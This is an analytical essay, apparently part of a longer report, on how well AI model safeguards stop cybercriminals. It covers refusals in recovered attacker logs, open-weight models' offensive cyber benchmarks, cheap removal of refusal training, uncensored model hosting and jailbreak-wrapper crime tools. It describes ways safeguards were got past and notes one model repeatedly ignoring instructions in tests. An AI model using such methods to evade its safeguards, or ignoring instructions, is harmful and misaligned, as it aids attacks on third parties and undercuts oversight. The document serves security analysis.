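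Biasini advised companies, "Don't trust model guardrails." He wanted them to record what AI agents do on their networks and to set traps for hostile ones. This advice is sensible even if safeguards do slow criminals down, because a company cannot know which model an intruder will use or whether that model has safeguards.

In some cases, the models may have had nothing to refuse. Check Point Research describes an operation called Bissa Scanner, with more than 900 confirmed compromises, whose operator used Claude to read and troubleshoot the scanning software. The operator used the ordinary commercial service and nobody documented a jailbreak, so the case is poor evidence that refusals fail.

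### The refusals in the same logs

Talos's detailed cases contain many refusals, some of them firm, though its summary alone could give the impression that models hardly ever refused. When one user asked for a test of a company's systems, the model replied that this would be illegal without permission and asked for written proof. It would confirm certain flaws by reading information, but would not change or delete anything on the live system, whatever the user said about permission. Talos thought this user was either a novice trying to get into vulnerability research or someone with unethical intentions.

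The same was true of the Portuguese-speaking operator whose work Talos had trouble classifying. The model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and it declined to make a fake personnel form for collecting passwords. But in other conversations, the same person briefly claimed ownership, and password guessing and other active attacks followed. Talos described the safety boundaries as inconsistent, which fits the evidence better than calling them absent.

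Inconsistent refusals help people who keep trying. If a model refuses a request nine times out of ten, someone who asks twenty times has about an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one answer, assuming that each attempt is independent. The operators in the recovered logs had plenty of time to try again, and one of them switched to an uncensored model after being refused. Someone less patient, or less sure of what to try next, might have stopped.

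Access rules also worked in at least one case. Anthropic tracked a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attacker stole working keys from one AI vendor and tried more than a dozen routes to the model, but all failed. Developers can evidently keep some models away from criminals even when they cannot make publicly available models refuse reliably.

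### Criminals who leave no logs

The larger problem with the evidence is that much of it comes from attackers who made mistakes. According to Axios, Talos found its logs because the attackers had accidentally exposed them. The Aur0ra gang left a server open, and the OALABS attacker installed the agents on somebody else's machine. That attacker also asked Claude for help with a résumé that included the attacker's full name and education. Check Point Research concluded that every operation in its review was discovered through attackers' security failures or monitoring by the AI companies, and none through the victims' own defences.

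Recovered logs would greatly overrepresent people who got past the safeguards, even if the safeguards stopped many more. An active criminal who breaks into 14 companies leaves traces on many machines and gives many people a reason to investigate. Someone who asks for help with an attack, gets a refusal and gives up after an afternoon leaves a short conversation on a home computer that nobody will ever examine.

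The logs also leave out careful criminals, which may bias the evidence in the other direction. Skilled operators who protect their servers could be getting more help from the models than anyone in these logs. Or they may avoid guarded models because the developers can monitor their use. The logs don't show which is more common. They come mostly from people who persisted until they succeeded but were careless enough to be caught, and such people may not be typical of criminals in general.

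Developers' own cases have a different bias. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, though it does not depend on attackers leaving servers open. Together with the recovered logs, these cases give a better idea of what attackers can do, but they don't show how many tried and failed.

### What it would take to measure failure

We can't call safeguards ineffective at stopping criminals without knowing what share of attempts they stop. Suppose 100 criminals ask models with safeguards for help with break-ins, and investigators learn only that ten of them got it. The safeguards could have stopped any number of the other 90, so the share stopped could be anywhere from zero to 90 per cent.

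To show that safeguards had stopped no more than a tenth of these criminals, without guessing about the missing ones, investigators would have to confirm that at least 90 of the 100 had got through. The published cases fall far short of this, because nobody knows how many criminals have tried to use the models. Even a hundred more recovered logs would not help much if they were found in the same way.

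A random sample would need far fewer cases. If investigators picked 30 attempts at random and found that safeguards had stopped none of them, they could be about 95 per cent confident that safeguards stop less than roughly 10 per cent of all attempts. The sample would have to include people who gave up after one refusal, in the same proportion as among all criminals who try, and investigators cannot get such a sample from exposed servers.

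All of the more than 1,000 sessions in the OALABS case came from one attacker. Ten of them led to policy violations, a rate of about one per cent or less, which makes the safeguards look almost inactive. Counted by person, however, the case is a single attempt in which the safeguards were triggered several times and failed. A thousand sessions from a thousand different criminals, with the same number of blocks, would be much stronger evidence that safeguards barely slow criminals down.

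Judging the effect of safeguards also requires estimating what would have happened without them. Some people who give up after a refusal would have failed anyway, so safeguards should not get credit for stopping them. Others get through but lose days of work, which would not show up in a simple count of successes. In the Mexican case the initial delay was only 40 minutes, while the operator of the traffic-flooding tool had to argue over every repair. Both would count as failures of the guardrails, though the attackers spent very different amounts of effort getting past them.

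AI companies are best placed to collect better figures because they can see refused requests even when no crime follows. They could randomly sample accounts that asked for help with attacks and record how many stopped after a refusal, how many tried again and how many eventually got an answer. They would still struggle to tell criminals from legitimate testers, and they would be unable to track anyone who switched to another company's model or ran one on their own computer.

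## The view that open-weight models make refusals irrelevant

People who hold the third view think open-weight models make the dispute over closed ones largely pointless. Their argument goes like this:

1. Open-weight models are nearly as capable as the best closed ones.
2. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its refusal training.
3. Nobody can watch what people do with the copies or take them back.
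4. Refusals in closed models therefore protect very little, because criminals can get the same help elsewhere.

The conclusion also depends on open-weight models being good enough for the work criminals want done and on criminals being able to run them. That work may require much less than the best models can do.

In June 2026, soon after the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used the leading models had until then been "hiding in a panopticon", because the providers logged everything and could later expose the attackers' methods and targets. He thought this risk had helped to limit attackers' use of agents. With GLM-5.2, he argued, they could avoid the risk by training the model to agree to anything and running it privately. Saxe therefore believes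 that safeguards on closed models worked for a while, mainly through monitoring. He may overestimate how many criminals monitoring deterred, since Dupont and colleagues found little discussion of it on the forums.

Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, was less impressed by the safeguards themselves, noting that closed models had done little to hinder the attacker in the OALABS case. He called trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to work on securing computer systems instead. But he acknowledged that attackers could not simply tell an open-weight model to carry out a whole campaign. In his view, experts who used the models to work faster gained the most.

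George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, stated this view most strongly. He told a conference in November 2026 that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). In the same remarks, he said open-weight models were getting "almost as good" as the best ones, a milder claim that the tests support better.

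### Measuring the gap

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examines GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for a closed model that had done about equally well and counted the months between their releases.

The institute used two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which required particular skills such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 tasks suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest eight usually required more than ten years' experience.

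The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, starting with the attacker already inside. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model tried it ten times.

| Test | Open-weight model | How it compared with closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
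| 70 narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| 32-step attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for cyber work | More than 7 months |

AISI summarised the gap as 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, it had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro's result in the simulated attack falls outside the newer range, so the evidence that the gap has narrowed is strongest for GLM-5.2 and for short tasks.

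AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not carry out a long plan. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks may be harder.

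However, the institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warned against applying the results to other abilities. The results don't show how well these models write scam scripts or translate messages, which is all that many criminals want from them.

A gap of four months can also mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 at about the level of the best models from February. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the biggest advances in cyber capability that AISI had ever measured, so GLM-5.2 was far behind the best models when it came out.

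The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured this difference with ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the later fix, and must build the most powerful attack it can. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 completed 21.4 per cent of the possible stages, compared with 38.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview.

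The practical difference may be smaller for criminals. CAISI switched off the closed models' filters before testing them, which members of the public cannot do, and the public could not use Mythos Preview at all. A criminal has to choose between an open-weight model that will do anything and a better closed model that may refuse or report the work. Tests of raw ability don't measure this disadvantage of closed models.

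### Longer attacks and stronger models

Open-weight models have had more trouble with long attacks than with short tasks. When the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.2, the model solved none of the challenges in a suite of multi-stage attacks. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model often surveyed the target or completed an early break-in but then failed to get through the remaining stages.

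Open-weight models have improved quickly since then. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release for download. On the same 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

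The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Many criminals already have a way in, as the Aur0ra gang did. A success rate of one in ten would be of little use to a spy who needs to enter one particular ministry, but might be enough for a gang with stolen passwords for a hundred small firms. The simulated network contained a deliberate path for the attacker to follow, so this rate is not a good estimate of how often the model would succeed against real companies.

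In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a stronger model that it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. The following month, Anthropic published the most worrying results so far in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent), and Mythos Preview in 56. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that, in a separate test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on that test.

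These differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance. Within about five months of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, anyone could download a model that did about as well on these two tests.

The 12 per cent figure concerns flaws that the browser's developers had already fixed, and the model had the fixes to work from, so an attack of this kind threatens people who have not updated their software. Anthropic also found some evidence of a more serious ability. Vonk reported that an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

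Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a free competitor is dangerous. But government testers have also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work, and Japan's AI safety institute found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

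Irregular's later tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is still unreliable over long attacks. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model but behind the leading models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that it also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. An agent that ignores instructions could make it harder for a criminal to stay unnoticed in a victim's network.

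The closed models had also improved in the meantime. Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined results from several tests for the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3 performed at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That gap is near the upper end of AISI's range for the summer. The two estimates used methods too different to show that the gap has widened again, but the estimates don't support the idea that it is about to disappear.

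### Refusals after a download

Tests of whether GLM-5.2 refuses harmful requests seem to contradict one another. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI gave the model 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even with publicly known jailbreaks added.

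CAISI's other results help explain this. When it ran GLM-5.2 as an agent on ten tasks that involved building attacks but had no openly malicious purpose, the model never refused. So GLM-5.2's refusal training does work on requests that sound criminal, but it lets technical work through. The operators in the logs from closed models benefited from much the same weakness.

AISI notes that even good refusal training is often easy to reverse in a downloaded model. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused. Vonk put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200. In one set of Anthropic's tests, the altered model complied with every harmful request.

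Attackers may not even need to alter an open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the test, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. However, the attackers in the recovered logs got past the safeguards on several Claude models by other means.

Z.ai tried to limit the danger by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. The reporters Baptista and Chen described several layers of protection, including screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and refusal training. Only the refusal training comes with a downloaded copy. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after its release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly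 as good at hacking*.

These tests all leave some uncertainty about how capable an uncensored version would be. CAISI measured GLM-5.2's abilities only with its refusal training in place. Removing refusals could damage other abilities, in which case a criminal would get a somewhat worse model than the published scores suggest.

### The supply of uncensored models

Criminals do not have to remove refusals themselves, because other people share models with the refusals already removed. The main source is Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open-weight models. It held about 700,000 language models by June 2024, far too many for researchers to install and test one by one.

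Lin and colleagues therefore looked at how the models were related. Developers often say which model they started from and what data they trained on. A model is probably uncensored if it comes from an uncensored one, or if its training data contains harmful answers or leaves out all refusals. The researchers started with 1,218 models they knew were uncensored and used a program to trace these connections among 17,104 models. The program identified 11,598 as uncensored.

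They then tested 84 of these at random, and all 84 were uncensored, so probably fewer than about 4 per cent of the models on the list are there by mistake. The check could not measure how many uncensored models the program had missed.

Lin and colleagues counted 25 of them that people had downloaded more than a million times each. But the most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was a general-purpose model that came without moderation from the start, and many of the people who downloaded it must have had ordinary uses in mind. Lin and colleagues' examples are also small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, whereas GLM-5.3 has 320 billion. A criminal who wants help with a difficult break-in would get much more from one uncensored copy of a leading model than from thousands of weak ones.

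Stokel-Walker found that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled uncensored. The earlier study's count was higher, but it also included models without such labels, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline. By November, the site also hosted uncensored versions of GLM-5.3. The makers of one said they had tested it by having it produce ransomware and programs that record what people type.

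Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that never refuses may not break this rule, since its maker can say that it has no particular purpose. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. It left up other models from the same uploader that had vaguer descriptions, and did not explain why.

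A policy based on declared purpose is hard to enforce, because an uploader can change the description without changing the model. Lin and colleagues also found that Hugging Face acted only when users reported a model.

Taking a model down does not remove copies that people have already downloaded or posted elsewhere. A third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found had spread to five other leading platforms. Still, Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, distinguishes a determined criminal who removes a model's safeguards from a popular website that offers the altered model to everyone. If small obstacles discourage small-time criminals, as Hughes and colleagues argue, having to search for a copy or alter a model themselves should discourage some of them.

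Criminals who download open-weight models might also infect their own computers. Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that a security researcher scanned all of Hugging Face's roughly 3.3 million public model pages in late November 2026 and found five models carrying malicious software. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, and at least two were advertised as uncensored. Five models out of millions is too few to deter many criminals, but those who download one would find it hard to go to the police.

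### What a few months are worth

AISI's main reply to the third view is that even a short gap gives defenders time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model without safeguards. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview for this reason, and Fasano and colleagues say those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and the owners of the affected machines install it, which can easily take longer than four months.

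During those months, refusals and access rules on the newest closed models still matter, because criminals have no equally good substitute. Each new generation of models starts the period again. The third view is therefore too sweeping, since safeguards can keep the newest capabilities from many criminals for a time.

The argument is much stronger for crimes that older models already made possible. The OALABS attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated attack, and CAISI placed its overall capabilities close to those of GPT-5.2. Someone who wanted to repeat those break-ins could probably do so with a free model, and better refusals in the next version of Claude would make no difference.

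Uren went further and suggested that the attacker could have automated the work to the same degree with a smaller open-weight model on a local machine. He reported no test of this. He may well be right about the simpler parts of the work, but open-weight models have trouble with long attacks, which is a reason to doubt that such a model could have handled all of it.

### Finding somewhere to run them

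The strongest open-weight models are free to download but expensive to run. GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters take up about 320 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than the graphics card in a gaming computer can hold. Saxe estimated that an attacker could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight H200s, Nvidia processors made for data centres. He expected compressed versions to need less equipment, though compression can make a model worse.

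A criminal who cannot afford the hardware can pay a company that runs open-weight models. The company can log requests and close accounts, so the criminal again faces the kind of monitoring that Saxe described. One reader of Saxe's article thought this might explain why DeepSeek's models had not become as popular with attackers as Claude Code. A criminal who rents a bare server and installs the model on it reveals less to the host, but needs more skill and must pay for as long as the server runs.

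A ransomware group could afford data-centre processors, but a criminal working alone could not. Open-weight models may therefore free better-funded groups from monitoring well before they help small-time criminals escape refusals.

That would change if one person ran the model and sold access to many customers. Saxe expected an underground market of this kind, similar to the existing trade in malware and stolen passwords. Customers would need neither hardware nor technical skill, but they would have to trust another criminal with their money and requests.

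### The same models in defenders' hands

Defenders also use open-weight models, sometimes because closed ones refuse to help them. When Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate a 2026 breach involving OpenAI's models, the leading American models refused because of their safeguards, so the company used GLM-5.2, Axios reported. Organisations can also run open-weight models on their own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, and the developer cannot later change or withdraw them.

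Z.ai made this argument when it announced GLM-5.3. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote. "It must also have an open shield." The company said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Vetted access to closed models can help some of the same defenders, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may find it easier to download a model than to apply for approval.

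Unrestricted models are useful to professionals who investigate vulnerabilities, as Woodward accepts, but an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while the system's owner has to find and fix all the important ones. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). She pointed out that the people who release such a model immediately lose control of it.

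Saxe called GLM-5.2 an emergency, and he wanted the best closed models to reach many more defenders, even if some attackers got access. He did not conclude that governments should try to suppress GLM-5.2. His case for wider access makes sense if attackers already have something nearly as good, but if they are still well behind, that access could help them more than he expects.

### Signs of criminal use

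Criminals are interested in open-weight models. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, members of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking. But he added that much of the AI-made malware that researchers had seen was not very good, and that criminals did not yet have the skill to match their ambitions.

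Lin and colleagues had earlier found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. The uses included malicious code and hacking, but also erotic role-play. That is few compared with the more than 11,000 available models. But downloading a model leaves no trace on a forum, so listings are a poor measure of how many people use one.

There is little public evidence that criminals were running strong open-weight models at scale by late 2026. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. That case is hard to interpret because an open-source agent can send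 requests to a closed model, and the attackers may not have been ordinary criminals.

A month without a known attack is little reassurance. No provider monitors a private copy of a model, so investigators would probably have to wait for an attacker to leave a server exposed. OALABS published its case about seven months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, the model the attacker had used. If the delay were similar, the first detailed accounts of crimes committed with GLM-5.2 would appear in early 2027, and those involving GLM-5.3 a few months later.

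Criminals may also have had little reason to switch to open-weight models, since the attackers in the recovered logs usually got what they wanted from closed ones. If closed models begin to refuse criminals more reliably, more criminals will have a reason to download an open-weight model, and it will become clear only then how good a substitute these models are.

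## Whether tools built by criminals can replace guarded models

Refusals by ChatGPT or Claude would matter much less if criminals could buy an equally good tool that never refused. Sellers have offered such tools since 2023, and one now charges as little as $8 a month. But most of the tools researchers have identified were somebody else's model under a new name, and buyers often got poor results or nothing at all.

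### WormGPT and FraudGPT

The best-known early tool, WormGPT, went on sale on the forum HackForums in the summer of 2023. Its maker, a 23-year-old programmer from Portugal, advertised it as an alternative to ChatGPT for illegal work. He told the news site Krebs on Security (2023) that it ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model, and that about 200 customers had paid for it. He also said WormGPT was no different from other uncensored models or a jailbroken ChatGPT, except that it had a large dataset.

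By early August he had blocked requests about ransomware, financial crime, drug trafficking and murder, and was trying to block the fake business emails that trick employees into paying false invoices. He wanted people to think of WormGPT as uncensored rather than criminal, but still told forum members that it would write malware most antivirus programs would miss. He soon announced that he was closing the project because of press attention. A seller whom journalists and police can find has some of the same reasons as OpenAI to turn customers away.

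FraudGPT appeared at about the same time. When Cisco Talos tried to buy it, the seller negotiated at length, then supplied a username and password that did not work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a program that would supposedly break through FraudGPT's own login page. Talos concluded that there was no working product, and several other buyers said the same seller had cheated them.

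In *Malla*, a study from Indiana University, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe similar trouble. They paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT but never received access to any of them. WormGPT did exist, since the security company SlashNext had used it to write a persuasive fake-invoice email in July 2023.

The Indiana researchers also traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That is well short of 200 customers, so the maker may have exaggerated or used other addresses.

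### Nine paid tools and 198 free ones

The Malla study, which is separate from the 2025 work on uncensored models, examined 212 malicious applications of language models ("Malla" is the researchers' abbreviation). Only 14 were paid services, which the researchers found by collecting 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums. The other 198 were free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can customise an existing model. The researchers identified eight underlying models, six of which belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic.

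The researchers obtained nine of the paid services, two of them as free samples. They gave each service the same 31 malicious requests, copied from sellers' advertisements, and made each request three times. Software then checked whether the code compiled into a program without errors, whether the emails were easy to read, and whether the fake websites loaded in a browser.

| Service | Price in 2023 | Code that compiled | Readable phishing emails | Fake websites that loaded |
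|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% | 87% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | 93% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 100% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 29% | 27% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 87% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |

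The tools' prices did not predict their quality. XXXGPT cost $90 a month and hardly ever produced code that compiled, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and did so more than half the time.

The free chatbots are a useful comparison because 197 of the 198 combined an ordinary model with a jailbreak, which is roughly what a criminal could do without paying anyone. The code they wrote compiled 26 per cent of the time on Poe and 30 per cent on FlowGPT, compared with an average of about 37 per cent for the nine paid services, five of which did no better than the FlowGPT average. The free chatbots' figures are slightly inflated because the researchers had already dropped those that never gave a usable answer, but buyers of the paid services still got little for their money on average.

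Code that compiles may not do what a criminal wants. Two security professionals reviewed 30 samples that had compiled and escaped detection, and judged 26 of them could do something malicious. The services did much worse when the researchers asked for programs that exploited two known flaws in one piece of software. They produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Eight of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw.

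The phishing material was also weak. The researchers showed a mixture of genuine and fraudulent messages to 83 people, who recognised 78 per cent of the phishing emails from these tools but only 69 per cent of older ones written without language models. For fake websites, the figures were 73 and 58 per cent. The participants could not see senders' addresses or web addresses, and they wrongly suspected many genuine messages, so these figures are a poor guide to how often people would fall for a real attack. But they suggest that in 2023 a fraudster could have done better by copying an old phishing email.

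### What researchers found in newer tools

Language models have improved so much since 2023 that these scores do not show what criminals can buy now. Most of the newer evidence comes from security companies, whose tests have been much smaller.

Xanthorox, which its seller first announced in October 2024, received one of the more thorough tests in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, a report by Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo for the security company Trend Micro. The researchers asked it for two programs that an attacker might use, and both were clear, well documented and effective. Xanthorox was much less useful for research, because it had no internet access and no information about fairly recent vulnerabilities. The researchers did not test whether it could make phishing sites, because its seller threatened to close the account of anyone who used it for that.

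The seller claimed that Xanthorox used its own models on its own servers. Sancho and colleagues became suspicious when they found that the seller had put a lot of effort into a jailbreak, which someone who controlled the model should not have needed. Xanthorox's output also identified the underlying model as Google's Gemini. A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, but Google then confirmed that Xanthorox had been using Google's models in violation of the company's rules.

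Kriminal's seller also denied relying on another company's model. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, from ThreatDown, part of the security company Malwarebytes, reports that the service's website code named its suppliers, with xAI's Grok as the main model. ThreatDown did not report how well Kriminal helped with crimes.

Later products also used the name WormGPT. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two that the security company Cato Networks examined, one running on Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In late 2025, Unit 42, the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks, tested another successor, WormGPT 4, which wrote a ransom note and a working but rudimentary program for locking a victim's files. A free tool called KawaiiGPT produced similarly basic programs.

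Sophos asked Luciferus, the subscription service it found in August 2026, for a simple program that would give an attacker remote control of a computer. According to Markovic, the cheapest version supplied the code, which Sophos did not run. Sophos thought, with low confidence, that Luciferus used Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

MessiahGPT's seller claims to have trained a model from scratch on material that includes dark-web archives. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) could not verify this claim. It found that the service was live but reported no test of its answers.

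| Tool | Advertised monthly price | Underlying model | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MessiahGPT | From $8 | Unknown | No reported test of its answers |
| Kriminal | $12.99 to $99 | Mainly Grok | Which models it used |
| Luciferus | $22 to $75 | Possibly Qwen | One request for malware, without running the code |
| WormGPT 4 | $50 | Unknown | A few programs and messages |
| Xanthorox | $300 | Gemini, at least in part | Two programs and several research tasks |

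These tests show that some of the tools can write short programs and messages that a guarded model might refuse. None of the tests covered a long break-in like those attackers have carried out with Claude and Codex. Some sellers offer agents or let customers connect their own coding tools, but Sancho and colleagues could not test Xanthorox's agent and had to rely on a demonstration video.

### What the buyer is paying for

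These sellers almost certainly could not train a strong model. WormGPT's $28,325 would barely have paid for one specialist, let alone the computers. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), an overview by another security company, concludes that most products are wrappers around commercial models or adapted versions of open-weight ones. A wrapper passes its customers' requests to someone else's model, usually adding a jailbreak that the customers never see.

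This arrangement can save criminals a lot of work. Forum members complained that jailbreaks for mainstream models often lasted only a few days, and the seller of a wrapper can find each replacement once for all customers. If 100 customers would each have spent ten hours on this, the seller saves them up to 1,000 hours. Someone whose small fraud would be unprofitable if they had to keep finding new jailbreaks themselves might instead pay the seller only a few dollars a month.

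But sending all customers' requests through a few accounts makes them easier for the model's developer to notice. Sancho and colleagues think this explains some of Xanthorox's limits, since browsing malicious websites or adding criminal data could have alerted Google. Customers who avoid the developer's refusals may still face restrictions from a seller trying not to get caught.

Wrappers also get worse when developers improve the safeguards on the underlying models. If xAI trained Grok to resist Kriminal's jailbreak, Kriminal's customers would get refusals until the seller found another way around them. A wrapper therefore cannot make refusals irrelevant, because it depends on a guarded model's answers.

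Sellers of wrappers normally have to pay for every answer from the commercial model, which also limits how much they can offer at a low price. Kriminal's cheapest paid plan allows about 200 messages a month and its most expensive about 1,800. That is plenty for writing phishing emails, but an agent can use up messages very quickly. In the Mexican government case, AI ran 5,317 commands, which would be about three times the top plan's monthly limit if each command counted as one message. A seller who uses stolen access can offer more messages, but only until the account's owner notices the charges.

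Sellers of open-weight models have to pay for computers instead. Saxe thought running GLM-5.2 privately would take eight data-centre processors, so someone charging $22 a month would need many customers to offer a model that large. A smaller model is cheaper to run, but many buyers could run one themselves for free. In a 2025 study of uncensored models, Lin and colleagues found that about 20 of the 32 forum listings promoted ready-made applications. In the rest, users shared instructions for building a local alternative to the paid criminal tools.

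### How long the tools last

Only four of the nine services in the Malla study still worked in March 2024. DarkGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT had stopped when OpenAI retired two old models that January, and two others had lost their hosting. The five that stopped included the four best at writing code. A buyer who had chosen one of those four would have lost it within months, though nine services are too few to establish a pattern.

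Buyers who pay in advance take a considerable risk, because the service may disappear and they can hardly sue the seller. WormGPT 4 cost $50 a month or $220 for life, so the lifetime licence would save money only if the service lasted at least five months.

Tools that run on open-weight models should last longer, as Sophos noted about Luciferus. Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks drew the same distinction between the two later WormGPT products, saying that xAI could in theory recognise and cut off the one that used Grok, though the seller might come back. Mistral has no such control over copies of Mixtral, which the other product used.

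ThreatDown was less hopeful about stopping wrappers. Kriminal bought its models, web hosting, search and payment services from different companies, and each could see only its own part of the operation, which would make Kriminal hard to remove completely. But xAI supplied the main model and received the requests, so it could do more damage to the service than most of the other suppliers. If xAI cut off access, the seller would have to switch to another model and get a jailbreak working on it.

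The most durable arrangement is for customers to run the software themselves. Trellix found a seller offering one such tool, APEX AI, and noted that no AI company could ban its users or see what they did. However, its apparent successor is a website that charges $100 a month, so customers depend on the seller again.

When a developer closes the account behind a wrapper, it may still have the requests that the wrapper's customers sent. Those requests are under the seller's name, so the customers are better protected than if they had used their own accounts. But the seller can also read the requests and may know how to contact the people who sent them. Sellers often promise to keep no records, but customers can't check this.

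Criminals who buy a tool like WormGPT to avoid being monitored by OpenAI rely on a seller who may be easy to identify. Krebs on Security traced WormGPT's maker through his old forum accounts and published his name within weeks of the launch.

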